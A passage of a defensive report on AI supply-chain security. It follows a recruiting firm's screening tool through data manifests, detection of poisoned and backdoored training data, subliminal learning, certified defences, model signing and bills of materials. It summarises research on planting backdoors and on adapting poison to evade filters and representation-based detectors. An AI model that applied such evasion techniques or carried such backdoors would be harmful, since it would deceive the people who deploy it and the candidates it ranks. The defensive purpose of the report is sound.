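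The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free of known compromised data. A broker who has never searched its stock could sign this truthfully, because the certificate covers only known problems. They also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. Souly and colleagues' experiments make this doubtful for backdoors, since the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed barely rose with the size of the dataset.

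A manifest also doesn't prove that the firm trained its model on the listed files. That takes separate evidence about the training run. If the data was poisoned from the start, a manifest is mainly useful after someone finds a suspicious application, because the firm can then look up its source and examine everything else that came from there.

### The firm's two manifests

The firm makes one manifest for its own 140,000 applications and another for the broker's 60,000. The entries can look identical, but the firm knows much more about the applications it received itself.

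| Detail | The firm's own 140,000 | The broker's 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the application | The firm | Whichever employer the broker names, if it names one |
| Who wrote it | An applicant with a name and contact details, who may still be fictitious | Often unknown, especially if the broker removed the names |
| Who chose the label | A recruiter, whose login the old system may have saved | A recruiter elsewhere, or someone the broker hired |
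| Date of the earliest hash | The day of the snapshot | The day of delivery, unless the broker or an employer made one earlier |
| Changes before that date | Partly visible in old backups and database logs | Unknown |

The firm's own archive existed for years before anyone hashed it, and a recruiter or database administrator could have altered labels during that time. Old backups can extend protection to part of that time. If the firm has a copy from two years ago, it can hash the applications in it and compare the hashes with those of today's versions. Most differences will be ordinary corrections, but several hundred rejected graduates of one training college whose labels have since changed to "interview" would stand out.

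The firm should start checking the broker's data before paying for it. Brokers may let customers inspect a sample. If a customer approves the sample and then receives different data, that is a version of split-view poisoning. To prevent this, the broker can build a Merkle tree of all 60,000 applications and give the firm the root in advance. The firm then picks 500 positions at random, and the broker supplies those applications with 16 hashes each to prove that they belong to the tree. The full delivery must then produce the same root.

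This prevents the broker from swapping the data after the inspection, but it does little to find poison that was already there. A random sample of 500 has a 47% chance of missing all 90 doctored applications, and a reader might not recognise one that was in the sample.

The firm can ask the broker which employer each application came from, when the employer received it, whether any hashes were made at the time, and what filters the broker applied. Some brokers will refuse or will not know, in which case the firm should record the source as "unknown". Entering the broker's name would make the applications look better documented than they are. The firm should also keep the 60,000 applications separate from its own archive until it has searched them for poison.

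## Searching training data for poison

The searches that take the least computing compare applications with one another or check them against written rules. The firm already has a hash of every application, so it can find exact copies by looking for matching hashes. Someone who plants applications will probably vary them, but the firm can find near-copies by checking which applications share long runs of words. Written rules can catch an application dated after the job closed, or a diploma that no awarding body lists. But a rule catches only what its author thought of, and a trigger can be an ordinary phrase instead of an invented diploma.

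The firm can also compare word frequencies in the broker's data with those in a reference dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on this comparison on a standard backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter flagged every poisoned example (100% recall) and no clean ones (a 0% false positive rate).

### Odd text, classifiers and judges

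A language model can score every document for perplexity, and the firm can inspect or discard those with the highest scores. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents would probably stand out, but fluent poison doesn't. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers meant to poison a model's training data had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign answers, so a filter would have discarded the benign ones first.

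*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar failure on three datasets. The filter, set to flag at most 5% of clean inputs, caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. Flagging 5% of the inputs at random would have caught more. A filter for unusually low scores would have done better here, but a defender doesn't know in advance whether poison will score high or low, and an attacker can reword it until its score looks normal.

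Classifiers and language-model judges need more computation because they have to process every example, and some need training first. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples were ordinary questions and answers on the right subject, so they had few flaws for a quality check to detect.

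Judges do better when they are given a description of the attack. Draganov and colleagues gave a judge a full description of a published attack built around Israeli dishes, and it flagged every poisoned example, whereas word counts had flagged none. In practice, defenders rarely have such a description.

The best recent average detection results are for data that combines images and text. Across 19 attack set-ups, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a mean recall of 98.4% and a mean false positive rate of 5.4%. The best of the older filters in the comparison had a recall of 46.9% and a false positive rate of 23%.

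### Spectral signatures

Methods that need more computation examine how a trained model processes the data. Before a neural network produces an output, it turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. A backdoored model has learned to respond strongly to the trigger, and this response may show up in the representations even if the text itself looks normal.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a way to find it. Applied to the screening tool, it would work as follows:

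1. Train the tool on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the applications with one label, say "interview", and record the model's representation of each one, R(xᵢ).
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̂, from each.
4. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most. Mathematicians call this the top singular vector.
5. Give each application the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
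6. Remove the highest scorers. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the firm thinks the label could contain.
7. Do the same for "reject", then retrain the tool from scratch on what remains.

Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose four clean applications have the representations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a poisoned one has (10, 0.5). The average is (2.4, 0.5), and the points vary most along the first number. The clean applications score 5.76, 5.76, 1.96 and 1.96. The poisoned one scores (10 − 2.4)² = 57.76.

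Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small training images in each of ten categories. In one of the harder cases, they added 250 pictures of planes that contained a trigger and were labelled "bird". The method removed all but 57 of them. After retraining, the share of triggered planes that the model classified as birds fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images. In most of the other tests, the method removed all the poisoned images or left only a handful.

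The method works reliably only if the poisoned representations lie far enough from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that it works if the squared distance between the averages of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the examples with a given label. With a poisoned share of 5%, the averages need to be about 11σ apart to meet this condition. If 90 of the firm's 50,000 "interview" applications were poisoned, the share would be 0.18% and the distance about 58σ. The method can succeed at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so the formula suggests that they are harder to find there, but Souly and colleagues found that they remain almost as effective.

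### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also trains a network on the suspect data and separates the data by label. It takes the activations (the numbers that the network computes) from the last hidden layer, compresses them to ten numbers per item, and sorts each label's items into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm. Activation clustering produces a suspicious group that a person can examine, whereas spectral signatures give every item a score and require a guess at the maximum amount of poison.

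K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. Size is one clue. In these experiments, clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while poison usually formed a small group of its own. A more reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. A model trained without the poison tends to classify a stop sign carrying the trigger as a stop sign, which exposes the wrong label.

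In one experiment, researchers added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews, labelled them negative and mixed them into the training data. Activation clustering separated all the poisoned reviews from the clean ones. The most prominent words in the smaller group included the signature, "good" and "fun", so a person reading the list would quickly see that positive reviews had been labelled negative.

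Poisoned examples made up about a tenth of the negative reviews and 10% to 33% of a class in the image tests. If only 0.18% of the firm's "interview" applications were poisoned, k-means might well split the applications into nurses and engineers, with the 90 poisoned ones scattered across both groups.

Both methods also need labels. The screening tool has two, but pre-training text has none. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that read program code, again one label at a time. Every attack in that study succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

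### Attacks that hide among clean data

An attacker who knows about these methods can try to make the model's representations of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, did this without control over training. They gave some of the triggered images their correct labels, so the model could not rely on the trigger alone, and used weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than in the final attack.

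Each attack used 150 wrongly labelled images from CIFAR-10, and each defence was measured by the share of them it removed. The defences included SPECTRE, a later and stronger method of the same kind as spectral signatures.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch on the image | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
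| Faint picture, adapted to evade detection | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Small patches, adapted to evade detection | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Adapting the faint-picture attack to evade detection lowered its success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%. The adapted version also became much easier to detect when it used about 1,000 wrongly labelled images, because the model then inevitably learned a strong reaction to the trigger. The attacker therefore has to keep the number of these images small, though a small number is often enough for the attack to work.

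### How many clean items a filter flags

Even a very accurate filter produces many false alarms when poison is rare. Take a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

poisoned documents flagged: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 247
clean documents flagged: 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, and a tired reader could easily miss a well-written poisoned document. Discarding them all unread would remove only 0.1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents behind.

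If an attacker plants N poisoned documents and up to S can safely remain, the developer needs a recall of at least 1 − S/N. In the table, S is assumed to be 100 for the large collection and 5 for the firm's data.

| Collection | Poisoned items planted | Assumed harmless | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion documents | 250 | 100 | 60% |
| A billion documents | 2,500 | 100 | 96% |
| A billion documents | 25,000 | 100 | 99.6% |
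| The firm's 200,000 applications | 90 | 5 | 94.4% |
| The firm's 200,000 applications | 900 | 5 | 99.4% |

The thresholds are assumptions, not safety limits. The threshold of 100 comes from Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, where 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, but an attack that teaches a different behaviour might need fewer. The firm's threshold has to be lower because fine-tuning attacks have worked with fewer examples, only ten in Paxton-Fear's case. Five is a cautious choice, but nobody has shown that it is safe.

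Recall figures are also averages, and a filter may catch nearly all of one attacker's documents or nearly none, because those documents tend to resemble each other. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test drafts against it and submit only those that pass.

With the same 99% recall and 0.1% false positive rate, the firm would flag about 200 clean applications and 89 poisoned ones, so nearly a third of the flagged applications would be poisoned. A recruiter spending ten minutes on each could read all 289 in little more than a week. With TraceGuard's average rates, which come from a different kind of data, the firm would have to read about 10,800 clean applications to find 89 poisoned ones, which is roughly a year's work.

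The firm could discard the 10,800 without reading them, but a filter for unusual text may disproportionately remove text by people who changed careers or wrote in a second language. The tool would then learn less about such candidates. A developer of a general-purpose model can tolerate losing such data more easily than a firm whose product ranks people.

### Poison with correct labels

Most of the poison described so far has wrong labels, which a reviewer could find. In a clean-label attack, every label is right. An attacker might submit applications that all mention the invented diploma and are strong enough that any recruiter would invite the applicants to interview. A recruiter who rechecked those decisions would agree with them.

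*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests spectral signatures against such poison. Each test category had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged the 135 most suspicious. In most tests it found no poisoned images, and at best it found about half of them. The researchers had even specified which category to search, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Qi and colleagues obtained better results against an older clean-label attack. Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the poison and SPECTRE removed all of it, though activation clustering removed only a third. The two studies differ in the attack more than in the defence, so correct labels alone don't prevent a search of the representations from finding poison. It seems to matter more whether the poisoned images cause a distinctive reaction in the model. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible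 Defences* (2021) describes another approach to clean-label poison, which compares each item's representation with those of its nearest neighbours and treats the item as suspicious if their labels differ from its own.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design and repeat much of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

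A reader who inspected the numbers one list at a time would find nothing wrong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) generated new lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of open models. At least part of the signal therefore lies in how often numbers appear across thousands of lists, rather than in any single list.

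Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Tang and colleagues also found it across different models, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of one Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their pre-training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

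Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains a small adapter instead of the whole model, and found that the effect vanished if the adapter was too small or too large. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one set-up, a student model named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but only 12.9% of the time without that instruction. The rate before training was 8.9%.

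They also report that the effect disappears when training adjusts all of a model's weights. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect when training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. The two teams used different models and training settings, so neither result settles what would happen with the screening firm's base model.

A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the same route can pass on learned skills and backdoors when teacher and student share a base model. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods of preventing this transfer require the defender to know which trait to block. The screening firm should therefore ask the broker whether a language model wrote, rewrote or labelled any of the 60,000 applications and, if so, which one. This is especially important if the firm plans to fine-tune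 the same model.

### Poison that survives filtering and paraphrase

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary text. They instructed a teacher model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to give short answers to the prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, then every answer in which a language-model judge detected favourable feeling. The remaining answers look harmless, such as one explaining that an API is "a software intermediary".

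Student models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the subject, even when teacher and student came from different companies. The team tried ten defences, along with a control that removed a random tenth of the data. Word counts and language-model judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as for clean examples. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted made little difference.

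After training on the pro-Catholicism data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion 64% of the time with the random removal and 66% with the informed judge. Having another model paraphrase every answer cut the rate to 44%. The researchers call the reductions marginal, but some were large. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Ronald Reagan, paraphrasing cut the rate from 78% to 24%. In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini and the United Kingdom, the rate rose after paraphrasing.

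The team also tried spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE, and none of them stopped the attack. However, the team took the representations from a separate, general-purpose text model, whereas Tran and colleagues' method relies on a model that has learned the backdoor from the suspect data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the full method would perform.

The attack needs far more data than Souly and colleagues' backdoors. In the main experiments every example was poisoned. When poisoned examples were mixed with clean ones, the effect depended on their percentage, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Ninety doctored applications among 200,000 would probably not have this effect. The risk would be more serious if a broker ran all 60,000 applications through a biased model, because they would make up 30% of the firm's data. The study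 did not test a tool that answers "interview" or "reject", or formally check whether human readers could spot the poison.

### Limiting what missed poison can do

Since no filter catches everything, a developer can also try to make the poison that gets through less effective. The simplest way is to limit how much data any one source contributes. If a web dataset takes at most ten documents from each site, an attacker needs 25 sites to place 250. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because expired domains are cheap. A limit suits the firm less well. If the broker's data came equally from 30 employers, each would supply 2,000 applications, and a limit low enough to exclude 90 doctored ones would discard more than 95% of the purchase.

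A second option is to build a trusted subset to compare the rest against. The firm could use applications from people it has hired, because it has met them and checked their diplomas. It could then run a filter on these applications to measure the false positive rate on its own data. But the subset would contain only successful candidates, so the firm would also have to verify some rejected applicants by hand. Trusted data takes a lot of work to produce, and Chen and colleagues note that some earlier defences needed 10,000 to 60,000 verified examples for a simple dataset of handwritten digits.

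Robust training changes the learning process. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that select reliable examples during training or reduce the influence of poisoned ones. These methods require access to the model's internals, which a firm may not have if it fine-tunes through another company's online service. Lowering the learning rate is easier and hindered Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack, but it may also make the model learn the real task less well.

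Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence of the same name, in which the developer uses a hash to divide the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose the firm splits its 200,000 applications into 200 parts of 1,000 and trains a model on each. Ninety doctored applications can affect at most 90 of the models. Each changed vote narrows the winning margin by two, so a decision is safe if the margin exceeds 180, meaning at least 191 of the 200 models agree. The firm would then know that the tool would have made the same decision without those 90 applications. It could not be sure of this when the vote was closer, as is likely for many of the candidates who are hardest to judge.

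The guarantee holds whether or not the poison has a trigger or a wrong label, and nobody has to find the poison first. But each model learns from only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy, and the firm has to run all 200 models on each new application. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test results against more than 500 added images on a simple dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproven conjecture, that both methods are close to the best possible if the underlying models learn efficiently from few examples.

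The firm could also divide the data by employer instead of by hash. A dishonest employer would then control only one vote, no matter how many applications it doctored, but an outsider who applied to many employers could still affect many votes.

Text generation is harder to certify because a model produces a long series of words instead of one decision. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents what it calls the first framework for doing so. The full method is slow, and fine-tuning only part of each model speeds it up but weakens the guarantee. The screening tool is an easier case because it needs only a vote between "interview" and "reject". But voting would not protect it against a backdoor in the base model, because all 200 models would start from the same downloaded weights.

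## Signing a model and recording how it was built

The firm cannot search its base model's training data because it has never seen that data. It can still check that the files it downloaded are the ones the publisher released, and ask for a signed record of how the publisher built the model.

### One signature for a whole folder

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The firm's base model might come as four weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. If the publisher signed each file separately, the firm would have to check seven signatures, and an attacker could still combine a genuine tokenizer from one release with genuine weights from another.

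The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore supports a format with one signature for the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works like this:

1. Hash each file. The publisher's program computes seven hashes.
2. Build the manifest from these hashes.
3. Sign the manifest. If anyone later changes a hash or deletes a line, the signature is no longer valid.
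4. Publish the signature as a separate file next to the model. The model's own files stay exactly as they were.
5. Verify. The buyer's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

If someone edits the chat template, six hashes match and the seventh does not, so the check fails. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, hashing files individually lets a computer hash several at once and lets a buyer who needs only some of the files check those alone.

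Publishers lose part of this protection if they sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other small files, which people often change or add after the publisher signs the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking it whenever the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

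### What Sigstore adds

Under the traditional method, a publisher must guard a secret key for years. A thief who copies the key can sign anything in the publisher's name until buyers learn to distrust the key. OMS allows such keys but also works with Sigstore, a free signing service in which the publisher uses each key only once.

The publisher's program creates a new pair of keys and logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to that login. The program signs the manifest, sends a record of the signing to a public log, and no longer needs the secret key. The log returns a Merkle proof that it contains the record. The same kind of proof ties a single application to the broker's delivery. A buyer can verify the model years later because the log shows that the publisher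 signed it before the certificate expired.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the log's protection when it says that the log helps with monitoring, so that a rogue insider cannot release a model as if the company had signed it. An insider with the right login can still sign a model. The log only leaves an entry for the company to find, which does no good if nobody there watches the log.

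The buyer also has to know in advance whose signature to expect. Anyone with a suitable account can get a Sigstore certificate, including an impostor whose account name differs from the publisher's by one letter. The impostor's signature is valid and the log correctly records the impostor's name, so a program that checked only for a valid signature would accept the model.

For this reason, the verification command takes the expected identity and the identity provider as inputs. The provider matters because a different one might let a stranger register the same name. The firm should look up the identity on the publisher's own website or in a contract rather than on the model's hub page, because an attacker who had taken over that page could have replaced the model, the signature and the name together.

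*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that Sigstore's log, like a bill of materials, doesn't record which site distributed a file. This is a minor drawback for the base model, because a file with the right hash and signer is the publisher's file wherever the firm got it.

### Treating training as a build

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that open models have serious supply-chain risks, that attackers already exploit some of them, and that defences from open-source software can help. In the slides for their talk, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, they mark eight places where an attacker can interfere:

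- submitting an unauthorised change to the source
- breaking into the repository that holds it
- getting the developer to train from a modified source
- compromising a dependency
- compromising the training process
- uploading a modified model
- compromising the hub
- getting a user to pick a compromised model

Researchers have studied poisoned training data extensively, but the paper argues that other threats have had less attention. Its first remedy is signing models with Sigstore, which helps mainly against modified uploads and compromised hubs. The time this takes is a weak objection, since on a large server the team hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.5 seconds and the 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B in 32 minutes. The paper also argues that hubs could handle the signing without any change to AI tools, in reply to the objection that the tools still change too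 fast for a standard.

The second remedy would let a developer prove whether an item was in the training data without revealing the rest. The developer commits to a list of the data, much as the broker commits to a Merkle root. Like any manifest, though, the list doesn't prove what the developer trained on.

Mihai Maruseac of Google is an author of this paper, chairs OpenSSF's model-signing project and edited the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance. The three documents agree but are not independent endorsements.

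A signature on a model's finished files identifies only the publisher, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends that publishers also sign claims about how they produced the model and about its properties, such as a test score. The best-known format for claims about production is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Under SLSA, the system that builds a program from source code signs an attestation that lists the inputs and gives the hash of the result.

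Google proposed in 2023 that developers apply SLSA to models by treating training as the build and the data as a dependency. For the screening tool, the statement would contain:

- the hash of the base model
- the Merkle roots of the two sets of applications
- the version of the training script and its settings
- the identity of the training system
- the hashes of the finished model's files

Suppose an engineer at the firm adds 90 doctored applications to a copy of the data, trains a model on a private computer, and signs it with a genuine company login. The model passes the signature check. If the firm also requires a statement from its official training system, the model fails because it has none. The engineer might instead train the model on the official system with the doctored copy. The statement would then contain a Merkle root that differs from the approved one, but the firm would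 notice only if someone compared the two.

The training system should sign the statement with a key that the engineer cannot use. SLSA therefore ranks build systems by how well they resist tampering. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* describes four levels, from a basic record at Level 1 to sealed-off builds with two-person review at Level 4. Version 1.0 of the SLSA specification, released in 2023, leaves out Level 4.

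These statements are also useful after an incident. For example, Google says that if a machine-learning framework turned out to have a flaw, a developer could use them to find which models need retraining.

### Why training is harder to attest than compiling

With ordinary software, an outsider can often check a build statement by repeating the build. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, came out identical in continuous rebuild tests. When builds differ, the cause is often a timestamp or folder name in the file, which developers can standardise.

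Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large model just to check a hash, and the weights would probably come out different anyway, partly because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Only some processors combine the two operations by default.

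Liu and Tsai measured the effect on quantisation, which is far simpler than training. They compressed the same model into four formats on two computers with different processors and compilers. With default settings, the results differed between the computers for three of the four formats. Switching off the combined calculation made all four match and changed the model's perplexity by only 0.06%, within the margin of error.

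They had less success reproducing the calibration file, which some compression methods use to decide which weights need the most precision. They recomputed it from the same model and sample text, using the software version the file's publisher had named. None of the 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, but compressing the model with the new file changed 141 of its 335 tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold the weights. Training is harder to reproduce exactly because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

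A buyer therefore has to trust the training system's statement rather than repeat the training to check it. Suitable training systems are also harder to find. When Google made its proposal, it recommended existing SLSA build services only for training that doesn't need specialised AI processors, and its own tools offered experimental support for smaller models. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a secure area of a processor that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This reduces the need to trust the machine's owner, but the inputs may still contain poisoned data.

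### Bills of materials for AI

A build statement describes one training run, while a bill of materials describes everything in the finished system, including parts the firm added later. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, worked with the European Commission to publish recommended minimum contents for an AI system's bill of materials. The list has 50 fields in seven groups, and the screening firm could fill in only some of them on its own.

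| Group | Some of its fields | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author of the bill, date, author's signature | The firm |
| System | Components, data flow, intended use | The firm |
| Models | Producer, hash, training methods, predecessor model | The base model's publisher, and the firm for its own version |
| Datasets | Hash, origin, labelling steps, sensitivity | The publisher, the broker and the firm, each for its own data |
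| Infrastructure | Libraries, frameworks, hardware | The firm and any cloud company it uses |
| Security | Controls, certificates, known vulnerabilities | The publisher and the firm |
| Performance | Robustness tests, uptime | Mainly the firm |

The agencies distinguish the author of a bill of materials from the producer of a component. If the firm writes an entry for the base model, it is the author and the model's publisher is the producer. Readers can then see whether the information comes from the company that made the model or from a customer who copied it off a web page. If the author cannot get a version number or a hash, the agencies want it recorded as "unknown".

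Software tools exchange these bills in two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX is an international standard, and its third version has separate profiles, or sets of fields, for AI models and datasets. *Minimum Elements*, one developer's proposal for a program that scores bills of materials, includes a first, unofficial attempt at a layout for CycloneDX. In this layout, the model is a component of type "machine-learning-model" with a model card attached, and each training dataset is a component of type "data".

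AI systems also need an ordinary software bill of materials. The current official list of its fields is in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US agency CISA published in July with partners from many other countries. This list replaced a US one from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

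The G7 list is voluntary and acknowledges that a bill of materials does not provide enough security by itself. It recommends connecting the bill to tools that scan for vulnerabilities. If the malicious torchtriton package appeared today, the firm could search its bills of materials for the package and find every affected system. But a search for the 90 doctored applications would find nothing, because the dataset entry would contain only the broker's name and a correct hash.

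### What each record detects

The table assumes that the hash and the bill of materials are unsigned and stored next to the model on the hub. It also assumes that the publisher has signed the model and the training system has signed the attestation. Signing the bill of materials would protect it from later changes.

| Tampering | Hash | Signature | Attestation | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
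| Someone replaces the weights but not the posted records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it lists the hash |
| Someone replaces the weights, the hash and the bill | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An impostor signs and uploads a model under a similar name | No | Yes, if the buyer checks the signer | Yes, if the buyer checks the training system | No |
| Someone edits only the chat template | If it covers that file | If it covers that file | If it covers that file | If it lists that file's hash |
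| A thief signs another model with the publisher's login | No | No, but the log has an entry | Yes, if the thief cannot use the training system | No |
| An insider swaps the dataset before official training | No | No | Yes, if someone knows the right hash | No |
| A malicious library gets into the training software | No | No | Once someone reports it, if listed | Once someone reports it, if listed |
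| An intruder controls the training system | No | No | No | No |
| An honest maker unknowingly trains on poisoned data and signs the model | No | No | No | No |

In the last case, every record can be accurate, as with the broker who unknowingly resold doctored applications. The same is true if the maker plants the backdoor on purpose and describes the rest of the process truthfully. If the maker lies about the process, the signature at least shows who lied.

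### How many models have signatures

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload. This makes signing easy, but a signature made at upload cannot reveal tampering that happened between training and upload. The Coalition therefore advises developers to sign as soon as training ends, and again on publication.

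Figures for Hugging Face are older and much lower. It lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Jiang and colleagues in 2023 and Schorlemmer and colleagues in 2024 found that fewer than 2% of its models were signed this way. Both studies predate OMS, so they do not measure its adoption.

A signature also protects a model only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a tool that can check signatures automatically in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The tool verifies the model before a service starts, but only if an administrator has labelled that service for checking.

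The original publisher's signature also doesn't cover models that a third party has compressed. Liu and Tsai found that the original weights and any calibration file were available for at most 148 of the 198 popular repositories they examined. A buyer can often avoid this problem by downloading the signed weights and compressing them itself.

### Checking the firm's base model

Before downloading the model, the firm looks up who should have signed it and writes that signer's identity and identity provider into its approval rules. It then downloads one fixed version, with the signature file, and runs the verification command. An old version's signature stays valid even after the publisher withdraws that version, so the firm also checks that it has the version it intended to get.

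If the check passes, the firm removes any files in the folder that the manifest doesn't list. It copies the rest to its own storage and enters the version and hashes in its model registry. It should repeat the check before fine-tuning, since *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying a model every time someone uses it, including as the starting point for another model.

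Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the publisher's signature will not match the finished tool. The firm signs a new manifest for the tool and records the base model's hash as an input. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this signature chaining. Anyone who doubts the screening tool can follow the chain back to the exact base model. If the firm compresses the tool, it has to sign the compressed version too.

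If the check fails, the firm should not use the model. The cause may be innocent, such as an interrupted download or a publisher who edited a file and forgot to sign the new version. A similar oversight probably caused the mismatched hash in the Caffe Model Zoo. The firm can download the files again, and if the check still fails, it should ask the publisher through a contact it already knows.

When a model has no signature, the firm first checks whether the publisher signed its other releases. If they are all signed, the missing signature is a warning, because an attacker who can't forge a signature can delete the real one. If the publisher never signs, the firm can look for the same version in a catalogue that signs its models, or for a hash on the publisher's website. Failing that, it can ask the publisher to confirm the hash. Comparing copies from two hubs is weaker evidence, because it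 would expose tampering at one hub, but not if an attacker had uploaded the same altered files to both.

If none of this works, the firm can choose another model or accept that it doesn't know who made this one. If it keeps the model, it should hash the files on arrival and sign its own manifest, which should include the web page and date of the download. The firm can then detect changes made to the files internally and compare them with the publisher's hash if one is posted later. The registry entry should read "publisher not verified", because a colleague might later mistake the firm's signature for the publisher's.

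## Deciding which outside models to let in

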